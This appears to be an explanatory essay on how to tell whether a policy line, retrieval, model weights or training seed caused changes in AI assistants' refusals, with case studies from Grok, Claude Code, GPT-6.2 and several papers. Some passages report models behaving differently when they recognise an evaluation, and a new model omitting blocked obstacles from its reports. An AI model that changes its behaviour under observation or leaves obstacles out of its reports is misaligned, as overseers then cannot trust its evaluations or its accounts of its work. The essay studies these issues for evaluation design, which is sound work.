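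The prompt encouraged a search, but the choice of whose views to search for came from the model. Willison guessed that Grok searched for Musk's views because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI later gave a similar explanation. The queries and the pages they returned are better evidence than the reasoning text because they record what the system did.

In another user's run, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". The different documents may have caused the different answers, but one run with each set isn't enough to establish that. Running the same prompt many times with each set of documents would test it.

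xAI changed the prompt in stages. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that by 13 July the prompt told Grok not to base its preferences on its developers' public statements. By 15 July, xAI had added a line requiring answers to come from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

A separate change dealt with when to search. Willison (2025) quotes new instructions for Grok not to trust outside sources on questions about its own identity, behaviour or preferences. They ended, "Avoid searching on X or web in these cases." They were added because Grok, when users asked for its surname, had searched the web and found a meme about it calling itself "MechaHitler", which came from the incident of 8 July. Retrieval was a rival cause here too, because the same search could not have found that meme a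 month earlier.

The new prompt's line about independent analysis affects how Grok uses Musk's posts, and may also make it less likely to look for them. The line about avoiding searches affects whether it sees them. If a tester supplied the posts under both the old and the new prompt, the result could show whether Grok now relied on them less, but not whether it had stopped looking for them. To measure the total effect, the tester would let Grok search under each prompt and record how often it looked for Musk's views and how often it gave each answer.

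xAI's statement described the changes but gave no such rates. The company also said that it was working on a fix to the underlying model, so a comparison with a later Grok could mix the effects of new prompts and new weights.

Yu and colleagues tested a prompt that also acts at both points, requiring the model to consider safety before writing a search query and again before answering. With Wikipedia search, the prompt raised Qwen's refusal rate on the same harmful requests from 68% to 84%. GPT-4o-mini's rate fell from 85% to 76%, although the intervals overlap. The models searched freely with and without the prompt, so these are total effects and don't show whether the prompt worked by changing the queries or the final check.

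### Retrieval compared with a policy harness

Some operators control both the search and the policy through a harness, software around the model that controls what it reads and how it must reply. In *The Harness Is the Contract*, Kereopa-Yorke, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tested a harness they had designed. Their harness adds policy instructions to suit each question, limits the search to approved government sources, and requires the model to state in fixed fields whether it is refusing and what it is citing.

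Ten models from five companies answered 146 questions about public services and regulation in South Australia. Each model answered them once on its own, once with each of two ordinary retrieval systems, and once with the harness.

| | Lowest refusal rate | Highest refusal rate | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 1.4% | 97.3% | 95.9 |
| Simple retrieval | 2.1% | 39.7% | 37.7 |
| Stronger retrieval | 2.1% | 37.0% | 34.9 |
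| Harness | 6.8% | 28.8% | 21.9 |

Retrieval narrowed the differences between models, and the harness narrowed them further. Much of the range for models alone came from Claude Opus 4.7, which had the 97.3% refusal rate. Without that result, the range is 58.2 points, still far wider than under the harness.

For some questions, the harness also selected its instructions using the benchmark's own labels, which no deployed system would have. One of these instructions was to refuse unsafe requests. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues disclosed this and repeated the analysis on the 103 questions without these label-based cues. The range under the harness was then 18.5 points, so the narrowing did not depend on the cues.

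Their finding that the harness made models agree on which questions to refuse is less well supported. They measured agreement for each pair of models by dividing the number of questions both refused by the number at least one refused. The average rose from 0.19 for models alone to 0.33 with the harness on all 146 questions, but fell from 0.13 to 0.11 on the 103 questions without cues.

Even with those cues removed, the harness still had an advantage because, for every question, it moved the sources that the benchmark listed as correct to the top of the search results. Better search results could therefore explain part of the narrowing. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues attribute the differences between the harness and ordinary retrieval to prompts and policy because all three systems drew on the same collection of documents, but the systems ranked those documents differently.

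Refusals were also measured differently. With the harness, nearly all labels came from the field in which the model stated whether it was refusing. For models alone, a program looked for phrases such as "I cannot", so it could count "I cannot find that information, but generally..." as a refusal even if a useful answer followed. This may have inflated some of the highest refusal rates, including the one for Opus.

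The study is reasonable evidence that a harness can make different models refuse at more similar rates than retrieval alone does. It doesn't show how much of this effect came from the policy. Giving the ordinary retrieval prompt the same documents as the harness would be a first step towards separating the documents' effect from the policy's.

### What to log

Saved answers alone can't show whether a new policy changed the search or the model's response to the same documents. Someone with full records can check this, and can later supply the old documents to a new policy. For every run, including those in which the system chose not to search, the log should contain:

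- The query, exactly as the system sent it, and the tool or site that received it. The model writes its own queries, so they vary by chance and need a null comparison too.
- An identifier for each document, such as its web address or its number in the index. If identical queries return different documents, the index, the live web or the search engine's ranking has probably changed.
- The order in which the documents reached the model, because the same documents in a different order are a different input.
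- A snapshot of the text that the model received, after any trimming. A page can change while its address stays the same, and the software may pass on only part of it. Indira Saravanan and Fraser cut each article off at about 12,000 characters, and the text of one of their unrelated articles was only 32 characters long.

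## Several changes at once, and which line of a policy did it

Operators often change the policy and retrieval in the same update. Suppose one operator did this, and a tester later ran the same requests under all four combinations and found these refusal rates:

| | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 15% | 10% |
| New policy | 21% | 28% |

When users moved from the old policy without retrieval to the new policy with it, the refusal rate rose by 13 points, from 15% to 28%. If we count the policy change first, it adds 6 points (15% to 21%) and retrieval adds the other 7. If we count retrieval first, it lowers the rate by 5 points (15% to 10%), and the policy change then adds 18.

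The two answers differ because the policy has a larger effect when retrieval is on. Statisticians call this an interaction, and measure it as the difference between the two policy effects:

$$(28 - 10) - (21 - 15) = 12 \text{ points}$$

### Dividing the total

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages each change's contribution over every order in which the changes could be counted. If $N$ is the set of changes and $v(S)$ is the refusal rate with only the changes in $S$ in place, the share of change $i$ is

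$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Two changes can be made in only two orders, each with a weight of one half. The policy gets (6 + 18)/2, or 12 points, and retrieval gets (7 − 5)/2, or 1 point.

Lloyd Shapley proved that no other split satisfies a short list of conditions, such as that the shares must add up to the total and that two changes that always contribute equally must get equal shares. But these conditions express an idea of fairness, and nothing about the assistant makes them true or false. No experiment can show which split is right, because 6 and 7, 18 and −5, and 12 and 1 all fit the same four refusal rates exactly. More runs would only measure those rates more precisely. The Shapley split also makes retrieval look unimportant, although retrieval lowers refusals by 5 points under one policy and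 raises them by 7 under the other.

It is better to report all four rates, the policy's effect with and without retrieval, and the interaction, so that an operator who wants fewer refusals can see what each remedy would do. Restoring the old policy would cut the refusal rate by 18 points, and switching off retrieval would cut it by 7. These cuts add up to 25 points, more than the original rise, because either remedy alone removes the whole interaction.

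Measuring an interaction precisely takes more runs than measuring an average effect. With 400 independent runs of each combination, the policy's average effect is 12 points, with a 95% interval of ±3.7. The interaction also happens to be 12 points, but its interval is ±7.5, and matching the average effect's precision would take four times as many runs. The size of an interaction also depends on whether effects are measured as differences or ratios. If a policy doubled refusals from 10% to 20% without retrieval and from 15% to 30% with it, there would be an interaction of 5 points in the differences but none in the ratios.

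### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for weeks that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The company reports that the API was not affected.

| Dates | Changes in place |
|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium |
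| 26 March–6 April | Medium effort, and a bug that deleted earlier reasoning |
| 7–9 April | The bug |
| 10–15 April | None of the three |
| 16–20 April | A word limit in the system prompt |

Anthropic lowered the default effort because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. In its tests, lower effort had made the model slightly less intelligent but waits much shorter. The bug came from an attempt to reduce computation when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. The software was supposed to clear old reasoning once, but it cleared it on every later turn. The model kept editing files with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

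By Anthropic's dates, only the first two changes overlapped, but all three could easily look like one long decline. Each affected different users. Those who had manually chosen high effort avoided the first, while the second affected only users who left a session idle. Together, the complaints described a broad and inconsistent loss of quality. At first Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problem.

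Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to find. One, on the company's servers, changed how messages were queued for internal users. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested external builds. This was also an interaction, because the faulty code's effect depended on the display change. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

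Testing the same model through the API, as an unchanged control, could have narrowed the search. If quality had held there while Claude Code got worse, the fault would probably have been in Claude Code's own software. But that comparison could not have separated the effect of lower effort from that of lost reasoning during the twelve days when both changes were in place.

Users' logs have the same limit. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had begun editing files before researching the problem and that its reasoning had become shallower. This supports the users' view that something had changed, but either lower effort or lost reasoning could have produced the pattern.

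A shorter record of reasoning may show only that the model stopped sooner, as Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) point out. They tested a prompt that announces a token limit, and the effort settings built into two models, by comparing paired runs of the same question at the same point in the reasoning. Such a comparison can help distinguish a model that reasons more efficiently from one that only stops earlier.

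### One line and a 3% drop

The third change was a single instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Anthropic added it because Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, wrote more than its predecessor. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with the instruction in place for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew it on 20 April.

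Anthropic did not publish an uncertainty interval for the drop, the number of tasks in that evaluation, or the number of evaluations it ran. Readers need these to judge whether a 3% drop could be chance. Suppose the evaluation had 500 tasks, each model succeeded on 70% of them, and the drop was 3 percentage points. Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons gives a standard error of about 2 points for each model's drop, so either drop alone could easily be chance.

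The same drop in two models is better evidence than a drop in one. If the models' errors were independent, the average drop would be 3 points with a standard error of 1.4, and chance would produce a drop that large about 2% of the time. But with 20 such evaluations, at least one would show it by chance about a third of the time. Anthropic also tested more than one line, which made a chance result more likely. With 5,000 tasks instead of 500, the drop would be more than six standard errors, and the number of evaluations would hardly matter.

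So the published result alone is not enough to establish that the line reduced quality. It was still a good reason to withdraw the line, because doing so would probably only make answers longer. The evidence that the caching bug caused problems is much stronger, because engineers found the faulty code and its behaviour explains the symptoms users reported.

Anthropic also says the line did harm in combination with other prompt changes. Removing the line from the full prompt measures its effect alongside those changes. To show that the combination mattered, the company would also have to test the line without them, and it published no such result. Users who switched to Opus 4.7 on 16 April got the new model and the new line on the same day, so their complaints could be due to either or both.

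According to InfoQ, a Reddit user found instructions to be brief still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had withdrawn the word limit, and improved the output with a script that countered them. InfoQ treats this as confirming Anthropic's diagnosis, but the script addressed five problems at once, including advice not to reread files, and the user did not test the word limit separately. Other requests for brevity could also have remained after Anthropic removed that line.

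Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt, and to release riskier changes gradually. If Anthropic randomly chooses which users get a change first, a gradual release is also a controlled comparison.

### Grok on 8 July 2025

On 8 July 2025, xAI's Grok account on X posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation. Late on 7 July, xAI had updated an "upstream code path", software that runs before the model does. The update unexpectedly added outdated instructions and was live for 16 hours. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

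xAI reported that it had run "multiple ablations and experiments" and traced the behaviour to three lines. The first instructed Grok to speak bluntly and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". The second instructed it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce hate speech already in the thread.

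xAI published the three lines, its account of their effects and Grok's new system prompt. It did not publish how often Grok produced such posts with and without each line, how many runs it made, or which threads it used. Outsiders could not repeat the ablation, because xAI had removed the old code. They could add the three lines to a prompt of their own, but a harmless answer would prove little without the other instructions, the original threads and the same model.

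Some outsiders doubted the explanation. In Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, the computer scientist Talia Ringer suggests the update was probably a "soft launch" of Grok 4, which xAI released the following day. She also thought fixing the problem would probably require retraining. If the update was a soft launch, the model had changed as well as the instructions. xAI's statement contradicts this, but no outsider could check which weights were running.

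The historian Angus Johnston rejected the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok, and Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts* quotes him calling the company's explanations "easily falsified". Engadget also reports that Grok made some Nazi references without any prompting. An instruction to match a thread's tone explains those references less well than it explains replies to extremists, although the line about causing offence might have contributed.

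xAI's ablations changed the instructions on one model, so even perfect ablations could have shown at most that the lines mattered for that model. They could not have ruled out the model as a cause. Another model might have responded to the same lines with nothing worse than rude jokes. In that case, the posts required both the lines and something about Grok's training, and attributing them to the lines alone would be like attributing a whole interaction to whichever change we count last. Running the same instructions and threads through several models would test this.

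### Removing lines, adding lines and testing combinations

xAI and Anthropic both looked for the responsible line by ablation. A tester with ten lines needs eleven versions of the policy, the full text and ten copies that each lack one line. The opposite method starts with a neutral prompt and adds one line at a time, which also takes eleven versions. The two methods can give opposite answers when lines interact.

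For example, line A might forbid the assistant from giving a child's dose without the label, and line B might require it to send all questions about children's medicines to a pharmacist. The table shows two ways these lines could produce the same rise in refusals.

| | Neither line | A only | B only | Both lines | Effect of adding A alone | Effect of removing A from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
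| Either line is enough | 30% | 60% | 60% | 60% | +30 points | 0 |
| Both lines are needed | 30% | 30% | 30% | 60% | 0 | −30 points |

Testing two policy lines one at a time can make it look as if neither matters. This happens when either line is enough to cause the change and the tester removes only one at a time, or when both are needed and the tester adds only one at a time. When both are needed, removing either line undoes the whole change, so a tester who adds the two removal effects together counts it twice and gets 60 points for a 30-point rise.

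A factorial design avoids these errors by testing combinations. A full design for ten lines has 1,024 versions, but it doesn't need more runs than the simpler methods, because every run provides information about every line. Suppose a tester can do 1,100 runs and the refusal rate is about 30%. Testing eleven versions 100 times each gives a standard error of 6.5 points for the effect of a line. Switching each line on or off at random in every run compares about 550 runs with the line to about 550 without it, which reduces the standard error to 2.8 points.

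A fractional factorial design tests a chosen part of the full set of versions. For ten lines, 16 versions can estimate every line's effect if no lines interact. With 32 versions, interactions between pairs no longer distort those estimates, and 128 are enough to estimate every pair's interaction as well, if larger combinations have no effects of their own.

The main drawback of these designs is that the text needs checking. Some combinations will contradict themselves or refer to a missing line, and no operator would deploy them. An average over such versions may not describe any real policy. As with any edit, neutral text of the same length should replace each removed line.

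Testing many lines also produces false positives. If none of ten lines has any effect, ten tests at the usual 5% threshold will wrongly identify at least one line as responsible about 40% of the time. Ten lines form 45 pairs, so testing every pair would produce about two false interactions on average.

Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. The tester sorts the $m$ probabilities from smallest to largest, compares the first with $0.05/m$, the second with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, and stops at the first that is above its threshold. With three lines and probabilities of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04, the first is below 0.0167 and counts as a finding. The second is above 0.025, so neither it nor the third counts, although all three are below 0.05.

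The correction makes real effects harder to find. With twelve tests, the first line must have an effect of almost 2.9 standard errors instead of about 2.

### A study in which no clause stood out

Jonnalagadda (2026), in *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models*, used this correction when testing which part of a short system prompt had an effect. The prompt told the model that this was an evaluation, that safety researchers would review its response, and that they would compare the response with its behaviour in deployment. Of the study's 32,170 runs, 4,970 tested individual clauses.

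Six models answered safety-related test prompts under five system prompts: the neutral "You are a helpful assistant", each clause alone, and the full text. Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3 235B each answered 297 test prompts under every system prompt, and the other four models each answered 100.

The full text lowered Opus's refusal rate by 6.7 points (interval 3.0 to 10.4) and raised Qwen3's by 5.4 points (interval 1.4 to 9.4). The other four models showed no clear change. None of the 18 tests of a single clause on a single model was statistically significant after Holm's correction. No clause alone appeared to change any model's refusal rate by more than about 4 points.

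Each clause may still have had an effect on its own. If each contributed a third of the effect on Opus, each would lower refusals by about 2.2 points. Judging by the interval for the full text, the standard error was about 1.9 points, so a clause needed an effect of about 5.4 points to remain statistically significant after the correction. Detecting 2.2 points reliably would take roughly ten times as many test prompts.

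For both models, the sum of the three separate effects was close to the effect of the full text: −7.7 points versus −6.7 for Opus, and 5.1 versus 5.4 for Qwen3. Jonnalagadda describes this as compatible with simple addition but not proof of it. That caution is justified because the intervals for the discrepancy (−4.7 to 7.1 points for Opus and −6.7 to 7.4 for Qwen3) are wide enough to include an interaction as large as the full text's effect.

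The clauses replaced the neutral sentence instead of following it, so the sum of the three separate effects counts the effect of dropping that sentence three times, while the effect of the full text counts it once. The study never tested two clauses together or removed one from the full text, so it can't show what would happen if an operator deleted a single clause.

### Wording that signals a test

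This prompt changed refusals by telling the model that it was in a test. A behaviour policy could do the same by accident, for instance by mentioning reviewers or logging. If only the new version contains such a line, the change in refusals may come from that hint of a test and not from the rules.

A model can also recognise from the requests themselves that it is being tested. In another part of the study, Jonnalagadda used 200 prompts from a collection by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, half from evaluations and half from real use. All six models refused the evaluation prompts more often, by 7.5 to 13 points, and for five of them the difference remained significant after correction. The two groups also differed in topic, style and format, so the models may have reacted to those differences without recognising a test.

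Results from Opus 4.7 give a real two-by-two example. Announcing an evaluation lowered the model's refusal rate on evaluation prompts from 18% to 15% and raised it on prompts from real use from 2% to 5%. The average effect is zero, but the two effects differ by 6 points, which is the interaction. The interaction's p-value of 0.032 would pass an ordinary significance test, but it missed the 0.0042 threshold that Holm's correction set because the study made twelve comparisons in that group.

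Some models write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. Qwen3 did so on 2% of the evaluation prompts with the neutral prompt and on 23% with the announcement. For Opus, the rate rose from 1% to 6%. These rates are probably underestimates, because the strict definition behind them covered only 38% of the cases in which people checking the labels saw the model recognise a test.

A model's remarks about being tested are a poor guide to whether suspicion of a test changed its answer. In a first sample, Qwen3's refusals rose 22 points more on prompts where the announcement led the model to mention a test than on prompts where it never mentioned one. Jonnalagadda then repeated the experiment on new prompts with a plan filed in advance. This time the difference was −1.7 points, with an interval of −17.5 to 13.9, and refusals rose by 22 points even on prompts where the model never mentioned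 a test. A tester who discards only the runs with such remarks would therefore keep much of the distortion.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra had. He adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of evaluations, sometimes without mentioning it in its output. A fall in harmful answers between two such models could therefore reflect better recognition of tests.

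*Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots* describes an experiment with 200 rewordings of a published scenario in which a model is pressed to trade on inside information. Changes in wording and length affected models' behaviour even though the meaning stayed the same, and publication itself seemed to make violations more common. Policy tests should therefore include new requests that resemble real use, and compare how often the model mentions being tested under each version of the policy.

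### The same policy on different models

In the clause study, one text made Opus refuse less and Qwen3 refuse more. *MedConstBench* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of longer policies about medical ethics also depended on the model. The study gave ten open-weight models either a prompt with no ethical content or one of three policies: the American Medical Association's principles (AMA), guidance on health AI from the World Health Organization (WHO), or a short safety prompt based on "first, do no harm".

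Each model answered 400 clinical dilemmas under every policy. The other nine models scored its answers from 0 to 2 on twelve criteria covering respect for patients' choices, avoiding harm, doing good and fairness. The table gives the average scores for four of the models and for all ten.

| | No policy | AMA | WHO | "Do no harm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B | 1.52 | 1.54 | 1.71 | 1.56 |
| Phi-4 | 1.58 | 1.76 | 1.77 | 1.67 |
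| Yi-1.5-34B | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.82 | 1.62 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.57 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 1.45 |
| All ten models | 1.66 | 1.72 | 1.73 | 1.65 |

The WHO policy was best for eight of the ten models and had the highest average. But it cut Llama-3-8B's score by 0.32, while the other nine gained 0.10 on average. An operator who chose the policy for its average and used it with Llama-3-8B would have made the assistant much worse.

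The effect on Llama also depended on the questions. On 400 general medical ethics questions from a different set, the WHO policy raised its score slightly, from 1.70 to 1.72. On the clinical dilemmas, its scores fell on all four principles, including doing good, where most other models' scores hardly changed. Llama may have refused or given poor answers rather than weighed the values differently. The cause is unclear because Yang and colleagues did not measure refusals separately or control for the length of the policies.

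The scores seem reasonably sound. On 100 answers that three people also scored, the panel's scores correlated at 0.76 with the people's average, compared with 0.59 for a single model judge. But *MedConstBench* gives no intervals, and the scores for some models' best and second-best policies differ by only 0.01, which is far less than Llama's fall.

Yang and colleagues suggest choosing a policy for each model separately, and rejecting any policy that lowers the model's score on a principle by more than 0.1. Testing with 30 dilemmas led to the same choice as testing with all 400 about 90% of the time, and when it didn't, the loss in overall score was below 0.02. A check this small is practical to repeat whenever the model changes.

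### A new model with new instructions

OpenAI made several changes at once in its November 2026 release. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced two models for ChatGPT Work, the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In two tests, the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that it says substantially reduce these omissions.

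A Codex user who moved to the new model got both changes. The figures below are invented examples of how often a report might leave out an obstacle.

| | Old Codex instructions | New Codex instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 10% | 4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 20% | 10% |

In this example, the new model doubled the rate of omissions and the new instructions halved it, so the user sees 10% before and after and may conclude that nothing has changed. A developer who calls the model through the API, without Codex's instructions, sees the rate rise to 20%. OpenAI's statement compares the new model with and without the instructions. To find out how much the instructions would have helped the old model, someone would have to run GPT-6 Astra with them too.

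Refusals may also have changed for more than one reason. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after finding that the models had become less resistant to prompts designed to defeat their safeguards. A difference in refusals between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra could come from the new training, that adjustment, or both.

Early reviews may describe a different build of a model from the one later users get. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that testers complained of unproductive loops and of the models abandoning tasks too soon, but OpenAI believes some of these testers had missed last-minute improvements. If so, comparing their reports with later users' experience would mean comparing different builds.

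A new model can also change the effect of an old instruction. *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (Southern, 2026) reports that the new model writes more concisely by default, and that OpenAI suggests developers reconsider prompts that ask for concision. An operator who keeps such a line may get answers that are too short, even though nobody has edited the policy. The operator can test for this by running the old and new models, each with and without the line.

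## Policies built into the model by training

An operator who suspects that a line in the system prompt changed a model's behaviour can delete it and rerun the same model within minutes. But when a developer trains a policy into the model, the policy is spread across small changes to billions of weights, so testing an edited version requires training another model.

When a policy is trained into the model, each version of the policy has its own set of weights, so runs of two versions can't use the same model. At most, the developer can start from the same network and train one copy on the old policy and another on the new one, with the same method, settings and amount of data. Putting each policy's text in the system prompt in turn would let both runs use the same model, but that only tests how a model follows rules it can read.

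### From principles to training examples

In constitutional training, which Anthropic developed, a model corrects answers using a written set of principles, the constitution, and the corrected answers become training examples. *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the steps with a request for ways to ruin a co-worker's reputation. A model without safety training lists more than 35. A second model, which is given the constitution, criticises the list and rewrites the answer. After three rounds the answer is a refusal, and the developer trains the first model on the original request paired with that refusal.

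Different constitutions can lead to the same decision for different reasons. For example, the final answer cites a co-worker's dignity and rights under a constitution based on duty, and the risk of losing trust and cooperation under one based on consequences.

At Anthropic, Claude now produces such examples to train its successors. According to Anthropic's announcement of the January 2026 constitution, some of them teach the model what the constitution contains.

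OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about policy rules. A model first answers requests with the relevant policy text in its input and works through that text in its reasoning. Another model selects the good examples. The developers then remove the policy text from the input and train the model on the selected reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules. In a later stage, a grader with access to the policy scores the model's new answers.

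Chance affects both methods. Models generate the critiques, revisions and reasoning by random sampling, so the same policy document produces different examples each time. The training seed, a number that fixes random choices during training, sets the order in which the network is trained on those examples. Two models trained on the same policy will therefore differ, and a full repeat of the training would have to regenerate the examples as well as retrain the network.

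### Three models under each version

Suppose a developer trains three models on each version of a policy. All the models start from the same network, and those trained on the same version differ only in their training seed. The developer then measures each model's refusal rate almost exactly.

| | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 18% | 22% | 26% | 22% |
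| Version 2 | 21% | 25% | 29% | 25% |

The versions differ by 3 points. Within each version, the standard deviation is 4 points, although the developer trained all three models on the same policy.

A developer who trained only one model per version would have got one of nine possible pairs. The difference in refusal rate within a pair ranges from −5 to +11 points, and in three of the nine pairs the version 2 model refuses less often. If the developer happened to get the 18% and 29% models and ran each 10,000 times, the measured difference would be 11 points, with a 95% interval of about ±1.2. That interval is correct for those two models, but most of the 11 points comes from chance in training.

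With $S$ trained models per version and $n$ independent runs of each, the variance of the measured difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\Delta}) = \frac{2}{S}\left[\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{n}\right]$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$ is the variance between models trained alike and $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ is the variance of a single run. More runs shrink only the second term. For one model per version, going from 400 runs to 10,000 lowers the standard error from 6.4 points to 5.7, and no number of runs will bring it below 5.66.

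Training three models per version lowers the standard error to about 3.3 points. Six models give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of the usual 1.96, from −6 to 12 points. The developer would need about 30 models of each version to detect a 3-point effect four times out of five.

Using the same seeds for both versions may help. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) compared two sources of labels for safety training. It trained one model on each source with each of five seeds, then took the difference between the two models that shared a seed. On harmless requests that look harmful, the models trained on one source's labels had a refusal rate 5.1 points lower on average. The paper calculates its intervals from the five differences, so the intervals reflect variation in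 training.

Every seed in the table above gives a rise of exactly 3 points, but this adds less to the two averages than it seems to. Even if the policy had no effect, all three pairs would change in the same direction a quarter of the time. Sharing a seed also helps only if the seed affects both runs in a similar way, which it may not do here because the two policies have different training examples.

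### How much models trained alike differ

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues measured this variation in two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B. They trained each further on ordinary questions and answers, after removing anything related to safety, and repeated every training run with five seeds. They counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled.

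In the most extreme case, Llama models trained on the same data with the same settings fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests. Some of that range is sampling noise, because the answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.7. But noise alone would usually produce a range of less than 5 points across five identical models.

The extra training made every model substantially more harmful than the original, whatever the seed. Temperature had a smaller effect on the Llama models, and Fraser and colleagues note that someone who had trained only one model could have reached the opposite conclusion about temperature.

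As a control, they also trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions. Harmfulness rose far less than it did with the human-written answers, so most of the damage came from the content of those answers rather than the process of training. A developer could test a policy the same way, by training a control model on the same requests with answers written under the old rules.

Fraser and colleagues were not teaching a policy, but *Safety for Whom?* (2026) comes closer, because it trained Qwen3-8B to control what the model refuses. Between two seeds, refusals of XSTest's harmless requests differed by up to 8 points, and unsafe answers to harmful requests by up to 2.3. These are the largest gaps in 35 comparisons, so a typical gap would be smaller. Still, they suggest that needless refusals can be the less stable measure, so an operator trying to reduce them with a new policy may need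 to train more models to find out whether it worked.

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) found less variation. Across three seeds, the success rate of harmful requests had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 2.5 points. But three models are too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely. If the rates follow a bell curve, an estimate of 2.5 points is compatible with a true value from 1.3 to about 16.

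The largest of these experiments also varied the starting network. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used 25 data recipes for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Each recipe is a differently chosen and filtered collection of text. They took three separate pretraining runs for each recipe, then gave each resulting network the same safety training two separate times, with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models. The table breaks down the variance in the models' refusal rates.

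| Source of variation | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

The 49% doesn't show how much a behaviour policy matters, because it reflects differences in data recipe and every model had the same safety training. The other two shares are more relevant. If both policy versions start from the same network, only the 19% is due to chance. If the new version also comes with a new pretraining run, chance accounts for 51%, and the standard deviation due to chance is about 1.6 times as large. That ratio is very rough because the intervals are wide.

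All 150 models had 1 billion weights, and the figures may not apply to the models behind the main commercial assistants. Companies use far more safety examples, which could make their models more alike. They also use more reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and is trained to favour those that score well. That could make the models less alike, because a model's random answers affect what it learns next. A model that refuses nearly everything harmful can vary little on harmful requests, though it may still vary on borderline ones. Companies also test candidates and choose which to release, so a released model is not chosen at random.

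Few people can afford to check by repeating pretraining. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier project in which each pretraining run of a model with 7 billion weights took about 15,000 hours on an A100, a processor widely used for training. Repeating only the later training would cost much less, and a company could start from a network it already has.

### Four constitutions and one starting network

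Del Pinal and colleagues came close to the comparison that a policy test needs. They started every model from the same copy of Mistral 7B, which they had trained only to be helpful and which gave harmful answers to 92% of 240 harmful requests. They wrote four constitutions, based on virtue, duty, consequences and subordination to humans. For each constitution, they used critique and revision to produce 500 safety examples from the same set of requests. They then trained one model on each set of examples, along with 500 examples of ordinary helpfulness.

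They did this with three sets of requests, one covering many kinds of harm, one only harassment and one only illegal acts. The table gives each model's rate of harmful answers.

| Constitution | Many kinds of harm | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue | 4.4% | 22.0% | 9.5% |
| Duty | 6.3% | 22.8% | 10.2% |
| Consequences | 7.8% | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| Subordination | 15.8% | 35.8% | 19.4% |

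Each figure comes from one trained model. Del Pinal and colleagues sampled five answers to every request, and their intervals show how much the results might change with other requests. They don't report repeating the training with different seeds, so the intervals don't account for chance differences between training runs.

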